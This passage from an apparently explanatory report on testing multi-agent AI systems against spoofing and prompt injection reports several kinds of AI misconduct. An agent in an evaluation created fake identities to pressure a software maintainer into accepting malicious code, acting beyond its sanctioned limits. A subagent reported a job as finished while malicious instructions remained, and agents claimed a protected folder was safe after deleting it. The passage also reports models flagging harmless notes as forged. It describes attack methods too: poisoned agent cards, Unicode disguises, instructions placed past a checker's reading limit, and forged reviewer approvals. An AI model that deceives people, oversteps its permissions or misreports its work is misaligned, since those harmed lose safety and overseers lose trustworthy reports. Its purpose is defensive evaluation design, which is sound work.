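| | Out-of-context skills | Adds skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike characters |
| | Context pollution | Buries an instruction in harmless text |
| | URL pivot | Disguises or redirects the address for tasks |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves fields missing or contradictory |

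Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussion they settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included the text "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. The labels depend only on what the cards contain, so a plausible card for an agent that steals data would have counted as benign.

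### How well an automated check works

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, which checks a card before the orchestrator's model reads it. SECCARD first confirms that the card has the required fields. It then applies fixed rules that add points for warning signs such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses or skills that don't fit the description. Finally, a separate language model judges the card. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it can only cause a wrong verdict.

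The error rates below are for the judge alone. The researchers tested nine models on the live cards, on 600 manipulated versions of 60 benign live cards, and on 260 invented malicious or suspicious cards. The "bad" live cards are the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious.

| Judge | Live cards: bad ones caught | Live cards: benign ones flagged | Manipulated cards: caught | Their 60 originals: flagged | Invented cards: caught |
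|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
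| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The paper's main result is that GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. That rate reflects one false positive among 60 benign cards, and its 95% confidence interval reaches almost 9%. On the live cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad ones but also flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false.

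The false-positive rates are also inconsistent. The 60 originals were a random sample of the 282 benign live cards, so each judge should have flagged about the same share of both. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 25.9% of the full set, which predicts about 16 of the 60, but it flagged only three of them. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the paper does not explain it. The live results are the safer guide to how many genuine companies a checker would reject.

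The catch rates are probably optimistic for a different reason. The manipulations followed the researchers' own ten categories, and nobody revised them to get past the judge. The judge also reads only the first 6 kilobytes of the extracted text, which covers over 95% of the live cards in full. An attacker could put an instruction after that point, where the orchestrator might read it but the judge would not. The fixed rules for unusually long text might catch this. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not test whether the manipulated cards would mislead an orchestrator, so the results don't show how many successful attacks SECCARD would prevent.

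### One risky subagent among four

After Ana's agent has chosen its helpers, it still has to decide how much to trust each one. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using a benchmark called TrustFork. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could assign work to four subagents. One had a private instruction to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more control. The other three served the user. The orchestrator couldn't inspect or change files itself, so anything harmful had to go through a subagent it had authorized.

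The tasks came from 30 scenarios. In one, the user asked the agent to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool, which deleted more than it should. Mao and colleagues varied how many subagents the orchestrator had to consult and what labels it saw. A label could give a subagent's model, its tier (a developer's most capable model or a cheaper one) or whether it was from the same model family as the orchestrator. Labels could be true, false or hidden.

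The study tested eight orchestrator models in the OpenCode harness, four of them also in OpenClaw and four also in Pi, for 16 combinations of model and harness. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

The effects of false labels below come from the eight combinations that used OpenCode.

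| False label | What happened | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Family reversed | Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family reversed | Risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family reversed | Risky response determined the action taken | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Two models' names exchanged | Risky subagent received work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier reversed | Orchestrator called the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |

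The near tripling in the first row is the most striking result, but it is hard to reconcile with the next row. An orchestrator that gave the risky subagent work in 62.3% of tasks should have obtained its response in more than 25.9%, so the two rows probably count different sets of tasks. Reversing the family labels changed how often the risky response determined the action, the measure closest to real damage, by about seven percentage points.

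### Whether the labels caused the difference

The percentages in Mao and colleagues' paper compare tasks that differed in their models as well as their labels. According to the caption to the paper's examples, each comparison changed a label "together with its assigned pool", meaning the set of models behind the four subagents. Mao and colleagues attribute any shift in authority to the labels, because a task can relabel a subagent without replacing its model. That is true of a single subagent with a false name, but not of the comparisons between tasks.

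In one of these examples, the true labels were attached to a small MiniMax model and three models from other developers, while the false labels were attached to four copies of that MiniMax model. The orchestrator may have behaved differently because of the labels, the models, or both. Running more scenarios does not separate these effects, since each task position kept the same pool of models in all 30 scenarios. The paper gives no breakdown by label and pool that would separate them.

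Reversing the family labels also changed how many subagents had the favoured "family" label. If one of the four subagents belonged to the orchestrator's family, the reversal raised the number labelled as family from one to three. If the risky subagent was equally likely to be any of the four, an orchestrator that consulted only those labelled as family would get the risky response in 25% of tasks with true labels and 75% with reversed labels. The reported rates of 25.9% and 74.6% are very close to these.

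The match could be a coincidence, because some pools contained only one family and some tasks required the orchestrator to consult everyone. But an orchestrator's ordinary preference for its own family could produce the near tripling even if false labels were no more persuasive than true ones. A cleaner experiment would keep the four models and their instructions fixed and swap only the labels of the risky subagent and one other subagent.

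### Ignoring a warning

TrustFork's other main result, which does not depend on the comparison of labels, is that the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another subagent's evidence contradicted it. The rate ranged from 48.0% for MiniMax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode.

The 72.0% is a plain average of the 16 rates, so a combination with few contradictions counts as much as one with many. The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind each rate, but it may be small, since the paper lists only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. The figure is strong evidence that orchestrators often disregard warnings, but not that they act on bad advice in 72% of all tasks.

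In tasks where at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, the orchestrator adopted such advice 63.8% of the time when it chose freely which subagents to consult, and 33.5% of the time when it consulted all four. But the share of tasks in which the danger affected the outcome fell by only five percentage points.

The timing of the correction mattered more. When all four were consulted and contradicting evidence was available, the danger spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. If Ana's agent pays a transfer company and then learns that it is fraudulent, the discovery may not help much.

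### Why proving identity did not reduce harm

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, each with MiniMax-M3 as the only orchestrator. The first hid the subagents' identities behind the letters A to D. The second attested their identities by confirming to the orchestrator which provider and model each subagent actually used. The third required a fresh check of the evidence before every file change. The table shows terminal harm, a score from 0 to 100 for the final state of a run.

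| Harness | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before each change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm scores were higher with attestation in all three harnesses. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because attestation leaves the label visible and makes it more credible. This is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. The rise in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points. The judge scored runs in steps of 20, so a one-step change in 1% of runs would produce that rise. The paper gives no error bars, but if scores typically varied by 25 points between runs, two sets of 1,890 independent runs would differ by about 0.8 points by chance alone. The OpenClaw result is therefore not evidence of an effect in either direction.

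The rises of 6.5 points in OpenCode and 2.8 in Pi are harder to attribute to chance, although the tasks are not really independent because 63 of them share each scenario. Some of the rise could also come from agents that blocked fewer attacks but did no more damage, since a run scored 20 if it stayed safe because the agent avoided the danger and 0 if the agent blocked it.

In Pi, attestation improved six of the eight measures, including the orchestrator's awareness of risks, and worsened only terminal harm, but in OpenClaw it worsened seven. The other measures therefore don't show a general failure of attestation either. The tests used only one orchestrator model, so the results don't show whether another would react similarly.

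The experiment is more useful for showing which risks attestation doesn't address. The risky subagent was a genuine model with a bad instruction, so a truthful statement of its provider and model gave no sign of the risk. In one run with no defence and no spoofing, the orchestrator, GPT-5.6 Luna, asked a subagent to document a tool that contained malicious instructions. The subagent was correctly labelled as GPT-5.6 Sol, from the orchestrator's own family. Another subagent, labelled as Kimi K3, reviewed the result and warned that the instructions were still active. The orchestrator passed the review back to the first subagent, which left the instructions in place and reported the job as finished.

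Ana's agent could make the same mistake with a transfer company whose key, domain and registration are all valid. With those proofs, Ana can complain to the right company and her firm can block it next time. They don't show that the company's agent is following her wishes, or that nobody has tampered with the instructions it received.

Hiding identities had the most consistent benefits in TrustFork, improving 20 of the 24 results (eight measures in three harnesses), although terminal harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi. In these tests, the software kept the true identities and removed them only from the text that the orchestrator read. Ana's harness could likewise verify a company's signature in code, record which company it hired, and show the model a neutral letter with the price and pick-up time.

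The model would still need evidence to judge the work, because a check can't correct a bad choice if the harness never delivers a warning. In OpenCode, requiring a check before each change improved six of the eight measures, though it reduced terminal harm only slightly. It also more than doubled the average time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds. In OpenClaw, the same requirement made six measures worse. Mao and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence, because a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode.

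## How a spoofing trial is designed

Mao and colleagues changed the subagents' labels and the models behind them at the same time, so their comparisons cannot show how much of the effect came from the false labels. Designers can avoid such problems by deciding before the first run what they want to know, what the attacker can do, which sign of identity to falsify and what to keep the same. They also need to define the harm, choose the controls, and set the number of runs and when to stop.

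A small experiment from November 2026 has most of these parts. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested four frameworks for building agents: LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In the last of its twelve experiments, E12, an outsider posed as a trusted reviewer and claimed to have approved an action.

### The question and the attacker's powers

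A spoofing trial needs a more specific question than whether agents are vulnerable to spoofing. E12 tested whether an outsider can trigger a privileged action by writing that a reviewer has approved it, and whether requiring a separate record of the approval prevents this.

The result of a spoofing trial depends on what the attacker can do. In the twelve experiments, attackers could send messages, plant content for agents to read and pose as other agents, but they had no stolen credentials and no control of the computer running the agent. In E12, the attacker sent a message openly marked as untrusted. It contained an invented approval, a request number, an authorization level and instructions to skip verification. Testing an attacker who has stolen the reviewer's key would require a different trial.

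Designers should also report how much work went into the attack, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable agent look safe. Leong had a language model write 50 attack texts under a length limit that cut many of them off. When the model finished the same texts, the success rate across eight target models rose from 3.7% to 10.2% in one message layout and from 8.4% to 14.3% in another.

### What changes and what stays the same

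To measure the effect of a false identity, designers should change only the sender's identity between runs. For Ana's agent, they could send the same request for new dates once from the travel desk's registered account and once from a stranger's account with the desk's display name. If the stranger's message also sounded more urgent, they couldn't tell whether the agent had responded to the false identity or the urgency.

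In E12, all four frameworks used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the attacker's goal and the rule for success stayed the same as far as the frameworks allowed. Lazer and colleagues compared two configurations. In one, the executor, the component that can act, relied on approvals written in ordinary text. In the other, a dedicated reviewer examined each request and issued a structured authorization record with the approved action, the output file's name and the request number. A coordinator checked these fields before the executor could act.

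The second configuration adds a reviewer, a record and a check at once, so E12 can show whether the combination works, but not which part is responsible. A third configuration, with the reviewer but without the coordinator's check, would help separate their effects.

The layout of a conversation can affect a trial's results as much as its content does. Leong tested the same attack texts in conversations that ended with a tool result and in others that ended with a user message. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time when the conversation ended with a tool result and 54.8% when it ended with a user message. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell from 28.8% to 5.2%. The layouts differed in several other ways, so the cause is unclear. But a trial that used one layout for genuine requests and the other for spoofed ones could not separate the effect of spoofing from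 the effect of layout.

Companies can also change a hosted model without changing its name. If all the genuine requests run on Monday and all the spoofed ones on Friday, an update in between could look like an effect of spoofing. Running both kinds in random order on the same day prevents this. Leong repeated the layout test this way, with 16,800 runs in one shuffled batch, and got nearly the same results.

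### The forbidden effect

The forbidden effect in E12 was creating a marker file. If an agent created no file, the attack counted as a failure, even if the agent had accepted the false identity. A marker file is a good choice because ordinary code can check whether it exists, and it is harmless if the attack succeeds.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute. In one of Leong's experiments, agents often tried to delete a folder that contained the protected one. Two other models judged what the agents had written in 1,647 of these runs. In 1,023 of them, or 62%, both judges found that the agent reported a deletion and also said or implied that the protected folder was safe. (Some of the texts covered several messages, so the two statements did not always contradict each other.)

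The definition also has to cover near misses. In another experiment by Lazer and colleagues, a disguised instruction passed from a restricted component to one that could create files. The LangChain agent created a file but gave it the wrong name, which the researchers called a partial success. An automatic check that looked only for the expected name would have recorded this run as safe, even though the agent had created an unauthorized file.

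### What the forged reviewer achieved

In all four frameworks, the configuration that trusted text accepted the forged approval and created the marker file, while the one that required a record rejected it every time and created no file.

The first result is unsurprising because that executor was set up to rely on written approvals, but it shows that the forged message could work without the protection. The message's failure in the other configuration therefore can't be blamed on poor construction. Genuine reviewers' requests still went through, so the protection was not simply refusing everyone.

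Lazer and colleagues do not say how many times they ran E12, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. All four frameworks ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is easily fooled. When Leong tested 50 wordings of a forged notice, it tried to delete the protected folder, or one containing it, in response to 44 of them. Eight of the 29 endpoints in that test never tried to delete either. A newer model might therefore reject the forged approval even without a record.

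The authorization record succeeded against an attacker who could send text but had no stolen credential, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not comprehensively evaluate credential-based authentication. E12 is good evidence that a written claim of approval should not be enough, but it does not show how hard the record would be to forge. A follow-up could give the attacker a record copied from an earlier request, or the reviewer's stolen key. If the reviewer is a language model, the attacker could also try to persuade it to approve the request. The checks were partly written for the experiment, so developers who install one of these frameworks do not automatically get the same protection.

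### From believing a claim to causing harm

When an attack fails, either the model or the software around it may have stopped it. In another of the twelve experiments, malicious instructions told agents in four frameworks to run commands that would delete a directory. No directory was lost, so the attack success rate was zero for all four. The LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw agents never tried to run the commands, but the LangChain agent did, and an approval step stopped it.

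A trial should record separately whether the agent believed the claim, whether it attempted the forbidden action, whether something blocked the action, and whether the effect occurred. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, October 2026) sorts outcomes into four classes that cover most of these. In Han's tests, one agent sent malicious tasks to another over A2A. If the receiving agent complied, it installed a program that gave the attacker access to decoy files. Han combined three agents, five models and three versions of the attack, and ran each combination 20 times.

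| Class | What happened | What stopped the attack | Runs |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | The model carried out none of the malicious task | The model | 451 (50.1%) |
| B | The model began the malicious task, then stopped by itself | The model | 124 (13.8%) |
| C | The model went through with the task, but a block stopped it taking effect | The agent's software | 82 (9.1%) |
| D | The attacker obtained the decoy data | Nothing | 243 (27.0%) |

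Han calls the 9.1% in class C the interception rate. It understates how well the software did, because its denominator includes the attacks that the model had already stopped. The software blocked 82 (about 25%) of the 325 attacks that the model went through with.

The classes also reveal differences between the agents.

| Agent | Model refused (A) | Stopped partway or blocked (B and C) | Attacker obtained data (D) |
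|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% |

OpenClaw lost data about half as often as Claude Code, although the models refused fewer attacks outright in OpenClaw. The same five models, none made by Anthropic, ran in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes, so the difference came from the surrounding software. Hermes labelled messages as coming from an untrusted sender, OpenClaw labelled them only as having arrived over A2A, and Claude Code added no label. In follow-up tests, Han found that the models recognised attacks much better when untrusted content was labelled.

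A spoofing trial needs to add a false identity claim to this scheme, because Han's attacker logged in with a valid credential and the 27% is therefore not a spoofing rate. It also needs a fifth outcome, rejection at login. Han let every caller that could log in assign any task, because a rejection there would have fallen outside the four classes. In a spoofing trial, that rejection is usually the best outcome, since the false claim never reaches the model.

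The other addition is a measure of whether the model believed the message was genuine. If a model recognises an attack but carries it out anyway, Han classifies it only by its action. Belief is hard to observe. Leong found that a keyword search can mistake a statement that a message is not forged for a warning that it is. Designers can ask the model who sent the message, but they should wait until the run is over because the question may make the model suspicious.

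A trial also needs a way to classify each run. Han recorded the traffic between each agent and its model at a point that neither the agent nor the attacker could alter. An AI judge classified every run twice, and a person decided whenever the verdicts differed or the judge could not reach one. Han had chosen the judge by comparing six candidates' verdicts with human labels on a tenth of the runs. The judge used the same agent software and model as the attacker, which is not ideal, but the comparison with human labels reduces the concern.

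### Subtracting the control or dividing by it

Suppose Ana's agent obeys 60 of 100 requests from an impostor and 80 of 100 identical requests from the real travel desk. The two rates can be compared in two ways:

60% − 80% = −20 percentage points

60% ÷ 80% = 75%

The agent obeys the impostor 20 percentage points less often than the real desk, so it can tell them apart to some extent. It still obeys the impostor three quarters as often as the real desk. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 8 to 32 points for the difference and 62% to 90% for the ratio.

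Edelman and colleagues divided the impostor's success rate by the genuine user's (the control rate) to discount tasks that a model would refuse from anyone, but the resulting ratio doesn't show how often an attack works. In their AgentDojo tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar ratios, 63.1% and 65.9%, but the injected tasks succeeded 22.0% of the time against Opus and 43.2% against Sonnet. Someone choosing between these models needs the success rates as well. Ratios are also erratic when the control rate is low. For example, three successes by an impostor and two by a genuine user give an almost meaningless ratio of 150%.

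Neither calculation measures how much the false identity contributed. That requires a control that makes the same request with no claim of identity. Suppose the agent obeys 55 of 100 such requests.

| Question | Control | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| How close does the impostor come to being treated as the real desk? | Request from the real desk: 80 of 100 | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| How much less often does the agent obey the impostor than the real desk? | Request from the real desk: 80 of 100 | 60 − 80 | −20 points |
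| How much does the false name add? | Request with no claim of identity: 55 of 100 | 60 − 55 | +5 points |

The false name adds little here, and a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. The agent's main fault is that it obeys more than half of requests from anyone, so a better check of names would leave most of the problem unsolved. If it had obeyed only 5 of the 100 requests with no claim, the false name would account for 55 points. Leong's main sweep used this kind of control, comparing a memory record that carried forged authority with the same record without it.

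The control should also have the same layout as the attack. Gemini 3 Flash Preview ignored all 50 authorized deletions when the layout ended with a tool result, but carried out 26 of 50 when it ended with a user message.

Another control omits the attack to check that the agent can do its ordinary work. In the environment that Edelman and colleagues built, every model made the correct tool call in more than 95% of these attack-free tests, so general incompetence doesn't explain their results.

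### Genuine parties turned away

An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score in a trial that measures only false acceptance. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this by matching every phishing case with a legitimate one. E12 also included genuine requests. Lazer and colleagues say the agents completed them, but give no counts. Even if the agents had completed 20 out of 20, they could still have a false rejection rate of almost 14%, which for Ana could mean that her agent ignores about one real correction in seven.

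The genuine requests should include unusual ones, because real travel desks sometimes write from a new channel and real hotels sometimes change banks. If every genuine message comes from the usual account in the usual format, a harness that rejects anything unfamiliar will seem to make no mistakes.

A spoofing trial should also measure unnecessary warnings. Leong told ten models to look for forged claims, then showed them a neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing. According to both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion of the note in all 150 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 101, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Neither Claude model obeyed the forged notices in the same test. Their suspicion of the neutral note did no direct harm, but a user who gets a warning about every message will soon stop reading the warnings.

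### How many runs are enough

An attack that never succeeds in a trial may still succeed later. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

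| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In one of Leong's experiments, forged notices never succeeded in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the success rate. But those runs were split evenly across five levels of claimed authority and two models, so each of the ten combinations had only 30 runs and a bound of 9.5%. For 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, each would have to be about 16%.

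The gap between 1.0% and 9.5% matters because an attacker can choose the combination that works best. Suppose one level of authority succeeded 9% of the time against one model and the other nine combinations never worked. The average success rate would be 0.9%, below the overall bound, and the 30 runs of the vulnerable combination would have about a 6% chance of producing no successes.

Comparing two rates can take many more runs, especially when the rates are close. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, designers need about 82 runs of each kind to distinguish 60% from 80%. To test whether a new defence cuts the success rate from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300 runs of each kind.

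A spoofing trial also needs a rule for runs that end in technical errors. In a test of 15 models, Leong found that all 500 runs for GPT-5.5 had ended in a technical error, which the software had recorded as no deletion. GPT-5.5 appeared to have a perfect record even though it had never answered. It also made no deletions when Leong repeated the runs properly, so the original conclusion happened to be correct. Trials should report runs that end in errors separately and never count them as resisted attacks.

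### Runs that repeat one another

These formulas assume that each run provides new information. Suppose an agent leaks 40 of 40 secrets, five in each of eight cases. An agent that falls for a malicious email may well leak everything the email asks for. The 95% lower bound on the leak rate would be about 93% if the 40 leaks were independent, but only about 69% if the secrets in a case always leaked together, because there would then be only eight observations.

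Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs to which a clustered sample is equivalent as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Leong ran 50 attack wordings ten times each. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *ρ* was 0.97, which makes 500 runs worth about 51. For GPT-5-nano it was zero, so 500 runs were worth 500. Designers can't know *ρ* in advance, and it differs between models in the same trial.

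Some repeated runs produce identical responses, because many models give nearly the same answer every time when the setting that controls randomness is at zero. Leong counted 25 runs in which a model expressed doubt about a notice but obeyed it anyway, and these contained only 12 distinct responses.

To learn how an agent handles forged messages in general, testing 150 different messages is more informative than sending ten messages 15 times each. A few repeats still show whether a message works always or only sometimes, but the designers must decide how to combine the results. Wei and colleagues ran each of their 120 cases three times and reported the majority outcome, while Ding and colleagues counted a failure if any of three runs caused harm. If an attack works in 30% of independent runs, the majority rule gives a success rate of about 22% and the any-run rule gives about 66%.

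### When to stop

Designers who stop testing as soon as they like the result will mislead themselves. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, and a company tests its agent in batches of 30 runs. Whenever a batch includes a successful attack, the company makes a trivial change to the agent and runs another batch. Each batch has a 21% chance of containing no successful attacks, so the chance of at least one such batch in five is about 70%. The company could then advertise that no attack succeeded in 30 runs, although the agent had not improved.

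The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them. For the 300-run experiment, Leong decided in advance what result would end that line of attack. In the test of 15 models, the attack texts, models, sample size and analysis were fixed before the data came in. But no outside party held a dated copy of the plan, so readers have to take this on trust.

When attacks adapt to the agent, the designers need to limit the number of attempts. They can let the attacker revise a message 25 times, for example, but they should then test the final version on new tasks rather than just report the result of the best round.

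For safety, the trial should end at once if an agent contacts a real person or organisation outside it, even if the planned runs are not complete.

### Keeping the trial away from real people

In most spoofing trials, the designers can invent every party the agent meets, such as the hotel, the travel desk and the bank, and run them on their own machines. They can also give the agent canaries, unique fake secrets that are worthless to a thief but easy to recognise if they turn up elsewhere. Lazer and colleagues put one in a protected file to see whether agents would reveal it. Wei and colleagues started every case on a fresh cloud machine and intercepted anything the agent tried to send outside.

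The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) shows what can happen without such barriers. In July 2026, the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks. Agents using seven models tried to solve security challenges on these networks in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and those using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

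In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

An agent ended up spoofing people during the trial, although the trial was not about spoofing. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student who had warned the maintainer did not realise that the accounts arguing with him were AI agents, and their replies made him doubt his conclusion, which was correct. Neither he nor the maintainer knew they were part of an experiment or had agreed to take part. A trial that needs human subjects, such as one of how Ana's real travel desk responds to an impostor, should recruit people who have agreed to receive false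 messages and tell them afterwards which ones were false.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The agents had not broken out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

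No one was watching the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blames a lack of monitoring for this incident and similar ones at AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, defends the experiment as reasonable practice but agrees that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

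Poor containment can also make a trial's statistics unreliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent, so they were not separate incidents either.

AISI now intends to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, monitor evaluations live with the ability to block actions, and check that each task can be solved as intended. The argument for open access is that it makes evaluations more realistic, since a capable human attacker would have the internet too. That argument is weaker for a spoofing trial, because the designers already control both the impostor and the genuine party. They can test whether Ana's agent would pay a false travel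 desk without letting it reach a real bank.

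## What a trial result says about a real deployment

Suppose Ana's firm runs such a trial, and her agent pays the false travel desk in 3 of 300 runs. The attack's 1% success rate is specific to the messages the firm sent, the model that read them, the harness around it and the permissions the agent had. The firm wants to know how likely an impostor is to get money out of the agent next month. By then any of these conditions may have changed, and the impostor can keep trying.

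### Which changes call for a new test

Leong's test of the model o4-mini shows how much a rate can depend on the attack and the permissions. Agents received either one fixed attack or ten new ones, and their system prompt either did not forbid deletion or gave read-only access. Each combination had 200 trials.

| System prompt | Fixed attack: deletion attempted | New attacks: deletion attempted |
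|---|---:|---:|
| Deletion not forbidden | 96% | 0% |
| Read-only access | 40.5% | 0% |

A firm would have rejected o4-mini if it had tried only the fixed attack, and called it safe if it had tried only the new ones. The prohibition may not explain the whole fall from 96% to 40.5%, because the user's request changed along with the system prompt. The zeros also come from a single message layout.

Systems served under the same model name can give different results on the same test. Some providers return a code with each response, called a fingerprint, that identifies the system that produced it. In matched trials, GPT-4.1 attempted the deletion in 16 of 74 runs under one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 under another.

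Settings with no obvious connection to security can also affect a trial's result. When Leong limited each response to 500 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out only 25 of 50 authorized deletions, because the limit cut off many of its tool calls. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it carried out 49. The higher limit also raised the number of successful false instructions across the three models in that test from 31 to 36 of 42. Claude accounted for the whole increase, having looked safer under the lower limit because it was less able to act.

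| Change | Repeat the trial of the model? | Repeat the tests of enforced checks? |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or an update under the same name | Yes | Yes, to see whether it calls tools the checks don't cover |
| New system prompt, message layout or output limit | Yes | No, if the checks ignore them |
| New tool or wider permissions | Yes | Yes |
| New channel through which messages arrive | Yes | Yes |
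| New way to issue or verify credentials | Only if the model sees a difference | Yes |
| New kind of attack | Yes | Yes, if it targets the checks |

Leong recommends retesting after any change to the model or configuration, but proposes no fixed interval because the experiments did not validate one. To catch unannounced updates, Ana's firm could send the agent a small fixed set of test messages each week and repeat the full trial if the results change.

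### Attackers who adapt

The firm's staff wrote their 300 messages in advance, but a real impostor can revise each message after seeing how the agent responds to the last. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave an early demonstration of the difference this makes. It describes tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo environment. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful.

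The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's workplace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Both figures are for the best attack in a group, so luck may have raised them a little, but it can't explain the 70-point gap. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know an agent's surroundings in detail.

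The model dates from October 2024, so the 81% doesn't apply to current agents. But relying on known attacks is still a problem. Tan and colleagues found that six agents handled every old phishing email safely, but several failed against emails adapted to the agents. In another test, four of nine agents detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

Adaptation can also defeat a written instruction meant to protect the agent. Leong had a language model rewrite attacks against the best single prompt defence for GPT-4.1-mini, and within 50 queries it found a version that worked every time. A different model took 62 queries to find a version that worked in three of five trials, and this version then worked on all 120 held-out tasks. In later test periods the specific attack no longer worked on GPT-4.1-mini, so a measured success rate can become too high or too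 low over time.

People are often more inventive than automated attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make an agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

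These rates depend on whether the denominator is all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Overall, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

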